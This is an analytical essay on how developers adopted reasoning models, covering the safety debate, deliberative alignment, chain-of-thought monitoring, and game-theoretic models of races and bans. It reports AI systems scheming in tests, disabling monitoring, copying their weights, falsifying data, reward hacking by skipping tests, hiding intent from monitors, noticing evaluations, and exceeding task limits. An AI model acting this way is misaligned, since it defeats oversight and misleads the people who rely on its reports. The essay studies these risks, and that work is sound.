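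OpenAI's testers saw something similar in a hacking exercise. They had asked a version of o1-preview without its final safety training to break into a program on a server and read a secret text, but a bug kept the server from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the secret. OpenAI considered this harmless, and much of it was ordinary troubleshooting. But the company also wrote that the episode reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means, such as acquiring resources. OpenAI had recognised in its own model a small example of what alignment researchers had feared from planners.

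OpenAI (2024) published a system card for the full o1 in December, and the overall risk ratings were the same. Apollo had run more tests by then, and the table shows how often each model schemed in them.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1, given a goal but not told to pursue it strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled what it took to be its monitoring | 0% | 4% | 5% | under 1% |
| Tried to copy its own weights elsewhere | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
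| Secretly altered data to serve its goal | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |

Apollo designed these situations so that scheming was the best way to achieve the goal, so the percentages are little evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The comparison with GPT-4o is more informative, because the older model did none of these things in the same tests. METR found that o1, when given suitable software, scored about as well as people who had two hours for each task, and again did not regard the result as an upper limit. Any developer working on a reasoning model that winter could read all of this, so it is hard to argue that the followers had no warning.

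### The argument over the training method

Some alignment researchers objected to the training method itself. In *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), published two months after o1-preview came out, Abram Demski values ordinary language models for having absorbed human concepts from human text. GPT-4, asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, does not propose exterminating all life, and nobody had to define human values formally to achieve this. But the model has only a rough copy of those concepts, and Demski expects the copy to fail if training optimises hard against it, as reinforcement learning does. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the training process now finds the errors. The more developers rely on reinforcement learning, he argues, the closer they come to needing a specification of human values that is exactly right.

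Demski also thinks that reinforcement learning makes a chain of thought less useful to anyone reading it. When a user asks GPT-4 to reason step by step, the text improves the answer mainly because of what it means. OpenAI's training of o1 rewarded any pattern of text that led to better answers. Some of those patterns are better reasoning, but others may be phrases that prompt the model well, and in principle the model could develop them into a private language. OpenAI had admitted a version of this in September, when it wrote that the chains of thought might not be fully legible and faithful, "in the future or even now".

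Nadav Brandes's *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* followed in December 2024, after OpenAI had announced o3. Like Cohen, Brandes trusts models that imitate people more than models that pursue reward, partly because imitation does not train a model to plan ahead. He objects to "open-ended" reinforcement learning, in which a model earns reward by solving hard problems. Planning helps with hard problems, so this training rewards planning, and he thinks it also makes strategic deception much more likely. He does not object to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he thinks mostly teaches a model to use abilities it already has.

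Several people who shared these fears still saw something good in the new models. One commenter on Demski's essay thought that models trained to reason aloud might be safer than the alternatives, as long as their reasoning stayed faithful, meaning that the stated reasoning was what actually produced the answer. A reply that appears to be Demski's agreed, and called work on faithfulness perhaps the most promising near-term direction for safety research at the leading developers.

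Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, ranked the possible designs by safety. He thought ordinary language models trained with a little human feedback were the safest, even when programmers combined many of them into a larger system. Models trained to write long chains of thought came second, provided developers took measures to keep the text faithful, such as having another program paraphrase the reasoning so that hidden signals get lost. The same models without those measures came third, and models that reason in internal numbers that nobody can read came last. Kokotajlo believed that the ranking for capability was the exact reverse, and he expected companies to move down the list. He also pointed out that a faithful chain of thought helps people notice when they have failed to give a model good values, but does not itself give the model those values.

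Others disputed how far the danger would grow. Reward is dense when a model gets feedback on nearly everything it does, and sparse when feedback comes only at the end of a long task. Sparse reward leaves a model more freedom in how it succeeds, including by gathering resources. One commenter argued that training with feedback only once a year or less often would need so much time, and probably so much computing power, that other kinds of AI would overtake it. Demski was thinking of less extreme cases, such as a single reward for a complete mathematical proof. He placed chess at the sparse end of the scale and considered o1 a move in that direction.

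The participants also disagreed about the private language. One commenter noted that o1 seems to rely on its knowledge of human language when it backtracks, which would make human language hard to abandon. This commenter thought a language invented for mathematics would probably stay readable, because a program has to be able to check the results. Another was less reassured, citing Shinichi Mochizuki's supposed proof of a famous conjecture, which is written in something like mathematical English but is still very hard to understand.

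In the comments on Brandes's essay, the two sides came closest to identifying what they disagreed about. One commenter called chain-of-thought reasoning "a marked improvement" for alignment. At any given level of capability, the commenter preferred a weaker text generator that reasons at length in readable words to a stronger one that does more of its reasoning inside the network. The commenter granted that reinforcement learning probably makes a particular model riskier, and considered Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking riskier than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. Brandes replied that nobody should take the level of capability as given, because the first priority is not to exceed a dangerous level.

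Both of them could be right, because they were making different comparisons. Which comparison fits the developers' decision depends on what they would have done otherwise. If they would soon have reached the same capability with larger ordinary models, reasoning models may have been the safer route. It seems unlikely that they would have done so in the short run, because reinforcement learning had improved R1-Zero so much for so little extra computation. So Brandes's comparison seems better for the winter of 2024. Developers got more capable models sooner than they otherwise would have, and took on more risk by doing so.

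### How much of the defence survives

Bengio, who had co-written the proposal for a ban, responded to o1 about ten days after its release in a statement to Business Insider for *AI 'godfather' says OpenAI's new model may be able to deceive* (2024). He wrote that o1 reasoned far better than its predecessors and that its ability to deceive called for "much stronger safety tests". He also wanted more confidence that AI would behave as intended before researchers attempted further large leaps in reasoning, and he thought regulatory oversight was needed immediately. OpenAI replied that o1-preview was safe under its Preparedness Framework, and it announced o3 three months later.

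Bengio was therefore asking for restraint on the ability that developers were competing to improve. But he did not describe o1 as the kind of agent he wanted governments to ban, and he was one expert, though a very prominent one. Even a commenter who largely accepted Brandes's concerns thought they did not fully apply yet, because o1 and o3 were rewarded for answering questions correctly and not for achieving things in the world. The commenter called the argument against OpenAI's path "just not strong enough to convince the public or legislators", saw almost no chance that humanity would stop at o1 and o3, and expected people to build agents illegally if a law forbade them.

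The defence is therefore right that nobody had agreed to give up this technique, but developers had accepted some limits. Four of the six had promised in Seoul to abandon a model if its risks were extreme and they could not reduce them, so they had accepted in principle that some systems should not exist. They had not yet had to say which ones, and nothing in the tests of o1 suggested a danger that severe.

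There was clearly no safety consensus either, but that is only a limited excuse. Experts could hardly agree about a method that OpenAI had kept secret. Brandes wrote in December that he had found few credible reports of how developers had trained the newest models. DeepSeek published a detailed account in January, and by the end of February all six developers had released a reasoning model. If developers owed restraint only after experts reached a consensus, a company could avoid that duty indefinitely by keeping its methods secret and moving quickly.

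OpenAI could also have been more cautious without giving up reasoning models. METR had worked with o1-preview for six days, or two weeks including its time with an early version, and could not say how capable an agent built on it might become. OpenAI could have given the testers another month without an agreement with its rivals or a consensus among experts.

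## Were the safety gains that developers claimed real?

A developer that released a reasoning model for its safety benefits needed evidence of those benefits. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, gave two reasons to expect "significant advances for safety and alignment": people could read the model's reasoning, and reasoning about safety rules helped the model handle requests unlike those in its training.

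In September 2024, OpenAI had test results for the second claim. For the first it had little more than a hope.

### Who showed the reasoning and who hid it

OpenAI wrote that a hidden chain of thought, if it was legible and faithful, might let it "read the mind" of a model and one day watch for signs that the model was manipulating a user. OpenAI also thought that monitoring would work only if the model could write its thoughts in unaltered form, so it could not train the model to keep its reasoning within policy. The raw reasoning might then contain things OpenAI did not want to show, and users got a summary written by a model.

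The post also listed "competitive advantage" among the reasons for hiding the text. OpenAI did not elaborate, but a rival could presumably have trained its own model on the raw reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison found it frustrating that developers had to pay for reasoning they could not see. Safety may explain why OpenAI kept the raw text from the general public, but it is a poor reason to keep it from independent researchers, who could have tested whether the text reflected how the model reached its answers.

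Five months later, Anthropic made the opposite choice. It announced in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could read the model's raw thinking, except for rare passages that the company would encrypt as potentially harmful. Anthropic hoped this would help people check answers. Its researchers had also used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer to identify possible deception. DeepSeek had already gone further by publishing R1's weights, which let anyone running the model read everything it wrote.

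Anthropic was frank about the weaknesses of showing its model's reasoning. Its research so far suggested that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss", so it concluded that monitoring the reasoning of current models could not support strong arguments about their safety. It worried that attackers might study the text to find better ways around the model's safeguards. It also raised a more speculative risk, that a model might learn in training that people would read its thoughts and start to hide some of them. Anthropic called the feature a research preview, and in its next generation, Claude 4, it replaced the longest thought processes with summaries.

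At release, no developer had shown that readable reasoning made a model safer. OpenAI's hope that it would was reasonable, but OpenAI admitted in its system card that the condition it depended on might not hold. That hope was a good reason to study reasoning models, but a weak one for releasing a model when METR could not confidently set an upper limit on its abilities.

### Teaching a model the text of the rules

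The second claim rested on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in detail on 20 December 2024, the day it announced o3. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) starts from two weaknesses in ordinary safety training. A chatbot has to answer at once, however tricky the request. Its developers also never show it the rules, so it has to infer them from many examples of good and bad answers.

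Deliberative alignment puts the text of the rules into the training:

1. The researchers start with a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it a request together with the relevant safety rules, and instruct it to cite those rules in its reasoning. They choose the detailed rules by topic, because the full set is too long for the model to read at once.
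3. A second model, the judge, also reads the rules and scores each response several times. The researchers count only the lowest score, since any single reading may miss a problem, and they keep the responses that still score well.
4. They delete the rules from the prompts and train the first model to produce the same reasoning and answers without them. The model now has to recall the rules from memory.
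5. They apply reinforcement learning, with the judge scoring the model's answers to new requests against the rules.

In one example from the paper, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask how to take payments that police cannot trace. The model decodes the message, identifies the attempted trick, recalls the rule against helping with wrongdoing, and refuses.

A model whose reward depends on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good, so it matters whether the judge can see the chain of thought. In step 3 the judge sees it and rates its quality along with the answer. In step 5 Guan and colleagues hid it from the judge to reduce the risk of encouraging deceptive reasoning. OpenAI used step 5 for o1 and o3-mini but not for o1-preview.

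Step 4, however, trains the model directly on chains of thought that recite OpenAI's policies, and o1-preview went through it. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement in September that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought. Training on a fixed set of examples puts less pressure on the reasoning than reinforcement learning, which keeps rewarding any text that a judge accepts, but it may still make the reasoning harder to interpret. In a test on requests that a model should refuse, a model with this training cited the right part of the rules 75% of the time, compared with 27% for one without it. A reader can't easily tell whether the cited rule led to the refusal or the model just learned in step 4 to cite rules.

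### Better at refusing, and better at not refusing

A jailbreak is a prompt written to trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. StrongREJECT, an academic test, combines 60 forbidden requests with 35 jailbreak techniques. The score OpenAI reports counts only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request, or about three or four. A model could get full marks by refusing everything, so the researchers also measured how often models answered harmless requests. The table gives the main results from Guan and colleagues, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

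| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe answers to difficult requests for forbidden content | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Resists the most effective jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Answers harmless questions that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Translates or edits text from the user where the rules allow it | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Both reasoning models beat GPT-4o in every row of the results table, which is a real achievement because resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests usually conflict. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.94 on XSTest, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests, but only 0.05 on StrongREJECT, which tests whether it resists jailbreaks. On OpenAI's guidelines for answering people who talk about harming themselves, o1 scored 0.92 and GPT-4o 0.04. This is the paper's most dramatic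 gap, but it means much less because OpenAI had revised the guidelines after training GPT-4o.

OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the models and ran the tests, often using its own automatic grader. For StrongREJECT, it also had 35 trained reviewers check the answers, with at least two reading each one, and their ratings supported the result. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. In September, OpenAI reported StrongREJECT scores of 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for o1-preview. Three months later, it reported 0.37 and 0.66 for models of the same names, narrowing the gap from 0.62 to 0.29, and did not explain the difference in the paper.

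It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment, because GPT-4o and o1 differ in far more than their safety training. Guan and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments on a variant of o1-mini. Using safety data in both training stages worked better than using it in only one. Training also worked better than giving a model without this training summaries of all the rules in its prompt, but in this setup it made needless refusals more common.

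In their most impressive experiment, the developers removed every foreign-language and encoded example from the safety data. The resulting model still withstood encoded jailbreaks on 97% of forbidden requests, compared with 65% for a model with no safety training. On jailbreaks translated into other languages, the figures were 69% and 44%. The model had apparently learned something more general than a list of phrases to refuse. But the experiments did not include the same reasoning model with ordinary safety training, so they can't show how much the text of the rules contributed.

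OpenAI's claim about misuse was reasonable when the company made it, and nothing since has overturned it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company credits newer training techniques and has replaced the old tests with harder ones, so the reported improvement is evidence of continued progress on misuse and only indirect evidence for deliberative alignment.

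OpenAI also made a broader claim in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a summary for general readers, calling the method an encouraging example of how gains in capability can improve safety. The tests covered only part of that claim. They measured how models respond when a person wants something harmful and a written rule forbids it, but the worry about planning is that a model might pursue a harmful course of its own. Guan and colleagues acknowledged that the encouraging trend might not last, because more capable systems could reject the goals people gave them or seek power in pursuit of those goals.

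In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tried the method on this harder problem. They trained o3 to reason about a set of principles against scheming, then tested how often it acted covertly, for instance by withholding information it should have disclosed. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers could not rule out that this awareness caused part of the drop. Cohen and his co-authors had said that testing could not detect a model that behaves well because it suspects a test.

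### Catching a model that cheats

The hope about readable reasoning got its first substantial support in March 2025. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes training a reasoning model at OpenAI that was more advanced than o3-mini. The model earned reward when its code passed a set of tests. During training it learned two ways to pass without doing the work, either ending the program before all the tests had run or making the program skip them. Both tricks spread to nearly every task.

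The researchers had GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, look for cheating by the reasoning model. It caught 60% of cases when it saw only the model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. The share of its flags that were correct hardly changed, at 77% with the reasoning and 81% without, so it wasn't catching more cases just by flagging everything. The monitor's job was often easy because the reasoning model would write "Let's hack" and then do so.

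Baker and colleagues could count both tricks because a simple text search could find them once people knew about them. Nobody can count the subtler tricks that the monitor may have missed, though the researchers reported, anecdotally, that they had found few. They had also noticed that agents discovered more complex and less detectable ways to cheat as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning, the same training that gave monitors a chain of thought to read.

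In a second experiment, the team reduced a less advanced model's reward whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. At first the model solved more tasks honestly. After further training it still cheated, though less than a model trained without the penalty, and the monitor caught almost none of it because the model had learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

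This supports the decision, three months earlier, to hide the chain of thought from the judge in step 5. It also means that readable reasoning is a safety gain only as long as developers avoid putting direct training pressure on it. Baker and colleagues list several reasons they might be tempted to do so: users want reasoning that is fit to read, shorter reasoning is cheaper, and training against a monitor makes a model look better behaved, at least for a while. The researchers call what developers give up by resisting these temptations a "monitorability tax". Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. In some later training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, automatic graders had access to the chain of thought, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

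### Hints that the models used and did not mention

Another experiment from 2025 was much less encouraging. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 multiple-choice questions, some of which came with a hint about the answer. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or a piece of data attached to the question. In some cases it was a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. After checking that a hint had really influenced an answer, the researchers looked for any mention of it in the chain of thought. The faithfulness rate is

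number of responses that used the hint and mentioned it / number of responses that used the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and R1 39%. On the more worrying hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, Claude scored 41% and R1 only 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic's researchers suspected that a model's written reasoning would be more faithful if the model had to rely on it more, so they trained Claude further on difficult mathematics and programming. Faithfulness improved at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a last experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the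 hint in less than 2% of cases. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

The difference between this result and OpenAI's 95% probably comes mainly from the tasks. A model can follow a hint to option C without writing about it, but getting around the tests of a large program takes several steps that it has to work out somewhere. Anthropic made a similar point about its own study, saying that the questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought and that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid revealing its real reasoning. If so, monitoring works best when the task is too difficult for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. That would be reassuring for complicated misbehaviour, but only until models can carry it out without writing down the steps.

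### From "fairly monitorable" to a substantial decrease

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a broader way to measure this, with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some change a detail, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether a monitor can tell which one the model used. A third group tests whether a monitor can predict some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

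OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², which multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases that the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases that it clears).

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores zero.

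On these tests OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching actions alone in almost every setting, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. On one test, though, monitors did badly at telling when a model was shaping its answer to please the user. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs, but OpenAI warned that this was only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different result.

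Outsiders would have had trouble repeating the work on the newest models. OpenAI compared its own systems with three others whose reasoning was fully accessible, and the only one from Anthropic was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then almost ten months old.

The warning became relevant sooner than OpenAI may have expected. In mid-2025, several of its researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo later reported. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, less than nine months after publishing the evaluations, and stated that monitorability had fallen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease "substantial". Under ordinary conditions, with nobody encouraging the model to hide anything, monitors that read Astra's chain of thought did worse than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

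Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed and were more often empty or nearly so. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, but in two it did not. On one set of health questions, adding a detail to the prompt changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave an explanation that seemed unrelated to that detail. Astra, a far more capable model, thus showed the same pattern that Anthropic had found with hints.

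Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, but in one test this was because Astra was worse at concealing a forbidden act that both models carried out. A monitor with access to everything, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse with Astra.

The most likely explanation is the one Anthropic's experiment pointed to. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks it could manage this way may have become about ten times longer. Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had described the lack of this ability as reassuring. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors in adversarial tests where OpenAI told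 it to.

OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought. If so, it followed its own advice of March 2025 and monitorability still fell, apparently as a side effect of greater ability. The claim that people could oversee reasoning models by reading their thoughts was reasonable as a conditional hope in 2024, and by March 2025 real evidence supported it. Some evidence still does, since monitors that can read Astra's reasoning do substantially better than those limited to its actions. But that advantage is shrinking, and OpenAI expects that further declines like this one would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit, which it has not specified, without new ways to demonstrate that a model is aligned.

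### Safer per task, or safer as capability grows

OpenAI released Astra despite this because it considered the model better aligned than Sol. Its evidence came from replaying 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff with both models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

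This is the same kind of gain as the one in the deliberative alignment paper: a new model does better than the last one on a given set of tasks. Whether people are safer overall depends on more than that. Roughly,

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of serious misbehaviour × average harm per case.

At Sol's rate, a million tasks would produce about 1,350 flagged actions, and at Astra's about 630. If people gave Astra three times as many tasks because it is more capable, the total would rise to about 1,890. Each flagged action may also do more harm. Astra is the first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, which means that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Safety training mainly lowers the rate of flagged actions, while the reinforcement learning that makes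 reasoning models useful tends to raise both the number of tasks and the harm per action. The tests of 2024 could not have shown which effect would be larger.

One result in the system card also casts doubt on whether reasoning about rules makes a capable model follow them. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they forbade internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Deliberative alignment teaches models to follow clearly stated rules, and here a clear rule worked very well. But in runs that the institute chose as likely to go wrong, Astra reasoned about the limits of the task every time and often exceeded them anyway. The institute cautions that Astra might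 have acted differently in a real environment, since it frequently considered whether this one was simulated.

The good results are also weakened because the model may have behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo had only three days with the model and does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction.

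OpenAI tried to correct for this in its replay of staff tasks by excluding cases where either model had written that it might be in a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in the remaining cases. But this method can exclude only cases where a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol did.

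## What can adoption without a ban show about obedience to one?

Six developers released reasoning models while the belief that readable reasoning made AI safer still rested mostly on hope. It is fair to criticize them as incautious for this, but it isn't yet a reason to think they would have defied a ban. Whether it supports that conclusion depends on what "restraint" means.

### Holding back, forming a rule and keeping one

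Restraint covers at least three abilities. The first is holding back alone, which means giving up something profitable because of its risks while rivals remain free to pursue it. The second is agreeing on a rule with those rivals, including what to forbid, who will check and what happens to anyone who cheats. The third is obeying a rule once it exists, even when breaking it would be profitable.

A developer can have one of these abilities without the others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of facial recognition. Microsoft argued that people could use the technology to violate privacy or suppress political speech, and it called for regulation requiring companies to invest in safeguards. Without such a law, safeguards may cost a company more than they bring in, so it might sell a system without them but comply if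 a law required them. Another company might give up a product out of conscience but break a rule it considered pointless.

The race tested whether developers would hold back on their own, but only if they thought reasoning models were dangerous, since releasing something they considered safe would not show a lack of restraint. It is weaker evidence about whether developers would agree on a rule, because nobody seems to have proposed one for this technique. It is hardly any evidence about whether they would obey a rule, because none was in place.

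### How much the race should lower confidence in a ban

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how little "hardly any" is. The probabilities used here are assumptions to illustrate the reasoning, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose someone starts out 40% confident that the leading developers would honour a ban on a dangerous technique. Call that possibility H, and call the evidence, that they adopted the technique, A. Then

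P(H given A) = P(H) × P(A given H) / [P(H) × P(A given H) + P(not H) × P(A given not H)].

When no ban exists, developers who would honour one are very likely to adopt a profitable technique, and those who would break one are slightly more likely to, say with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99. The formula then gives 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.594), or 39%, so learning about the race has lowered this person's confidence by one percentage point.

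The table compares that result with two others. In the second row, developers adopt the technique despite a ban. In the third row, there is again no ban, but the definition of restraint now includes the ability to organise a ban.

| Evidence | Probability if developers have the restraint in question | Probability if they lack it | Confidence, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They adopted without a ban (would they honour one?) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 39% |
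| They adopted despite a ban (do they honour bans?) | 0.1 | 0.8 | about 8% |
| They adopted without organising a ban (could they organise one?) | 0.6 | 0.95 | about 30% |

Adoption is stronger evidence the further apart the two probabilities in a row are. In the first row, both kinds of developer are almost equally likely to adopt, so adoption is weak evidence of whether a developer respects bans. In the second row, developers who don't respect bans are eight times as likely to adopt, so adoption is strong evidence that a developer is of that kind.

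The six developers' adoptions are weaker evidence than six independent decisions would be, because each release probably put pressure on the developers that had not yet released anything. Even independent decisions would have lowered confidence only modestly, to 34%.

A critic could instead dispute the 0.95. To lower confidence from 40% to 20%, the critic would have to replace it with about 0.37, which would mean that most developers willing to obey a ban would also have given up reasoning models without one. That would be plausible if experts had agreed that the technique was dangerous, but it is much less plausible given that they disagreed and that any developer that held back would have watched its rivals go ahead.

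### Why careful developers race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can make even careful developers take risks. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

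A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same level of safety, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning would rise by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those cases it would now be more likely to cause a disaster, at a cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

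(ε/μ) × *se* = ε/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety. When μ and *e* both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With six teams, the chance is 83%, and halving the enmity among them lowers it to 67%.

Every team in this model would hate to cause a disaster, but they all cut safety anyway. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that greater trust and coordination could allow agreements that might move the teams away from the dangerous outcome. An observer who saw only the cuts might miss this possibility and conclude that the teams were reckless and would ignore any rule.

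They also found that knowing more about one another often makes the teams less safe. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1. The race to build reasoning models resembled this version more than the first, because developers published their benchmark scores and rivals stayed within months of one another.

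The model also assumes that being first is very valuable, which may not have been true of reasoning models. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader and sometimes do better. If being first brings little advantage, competition gives developers less reason to neglect safety. OpenAI's first rival appeared after only 69 days. A developer that expected such a short head start would have less excuse for rushing.

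### What a penalty changes

A simpler game shows how a rule can change a developer's behaviour without changing its character. Two developers each decide whether to adopt a risky technique or hold back. The payoffs are invented, and each cell gives the first developer's payoff before its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer adopts** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

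If the rival holds back, adopting brings 5 instead of 3. If the rival adopts, adopting brings 1 instead of 0. Adopting is better either way, so both developers adopt and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Askell and her co-authors call this a collective action problem.

If a ban imposes a penalty F on a developer that adopts, and the authorities detect a violation with probability *p*, the expected penalty for adopting is *p*F. When the rival holds back, the developer gets 5 − *p*F by adopting and 3 by holding back, so holding back is better once *p*F exceeds 2. When the rival adopts, the payoffs are 1 − *p*F and 0, so *p*F only has to exceed 1. Holding back is therefore better whatever the rival does if *p*F exceeds 2. This requires a penalty greater than 4 if the authorities detect half of all violations, and greater than 20 if they detect one in ten.

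A developer that adopts when *p*F is zero and holds back when it is 2.1 wants the same things in both cases, so its behaviour without a ban is poor evidence of how it would behave under one.

A weak ban can be worse for an obedient developer than no ban. When *p*F is between 1 and 2, each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one may adopt while the other holds back and gets nothing. A ban that covers only one of them has a similar result. The developer it doesn't cover adopts, and the other gets 0 if it obeys or 1 − *p*F if it adopts too. An American law with no Chinese equivalent might put American developers in this position.

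In September 2026, leading technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), it has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". In the game, a rule with no formal penalty works only if embarrassment or a guilty conscience outweighs what a developer gains by cheating.

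Askell and her co-authors list five conditions that help companies cooperate, and four of them correspond to payoffs in the table. Companies cooperate more readily when they gain a lot if all cooperate (the 3s), lose little if a rival cheats (the 0), gain little by cheating (the 5) and lose a lot if everyone cheats (the 1s). The fifth condition, trust, doesn't help with these payoffs, because a developer certain that its rival will hold back still does better by adopting. But if adopting alone brought 2.5 instead of 5, a developer would hold back even with no penalty for adopting, if it was more than two-thirds confident that its rival would too.

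A cynical reading of the race could do harm even if the evidence for it is weak. Askell and her co-authors warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. Developers that expect their rivals to break any agreement have less reason to make one or keep it.

The same paper discusses drug companies, which also gain by bringing products to market quickly but do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make unsafe products costly. This is some evidence that profit-driven companies can operate under strict rules.

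The pessimist's best reply is that adopting alone may bring an AI developer much more than 5. If a developer expected it to bring 50, *p*F would have to exceed 47 to deter it, and a company cannot pay a fine larger than everything it has. The game therefore shows that a ban can change what developers do, but not that any particular ban would be strong enough.

### Whether the missing agreement was the real failure

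A critic can accept all of this and still blame the developers for the absence of a ban. The critic would argue that companies that say they fear a technology should be able to organise limits on it, and that the race showed they could not. This argument is much better than the claim that developers would break a ban, and it is why confidence falls from 40% to about 30% in the third row of the probability table.

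The history gives it some support. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they described the problem, five years before the company released o1-preview. Several developers had also shown they could make rules together by joining the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a body for cooperation on safety. They could have raised the subject of training methods through these channels but don't seem to have done so.

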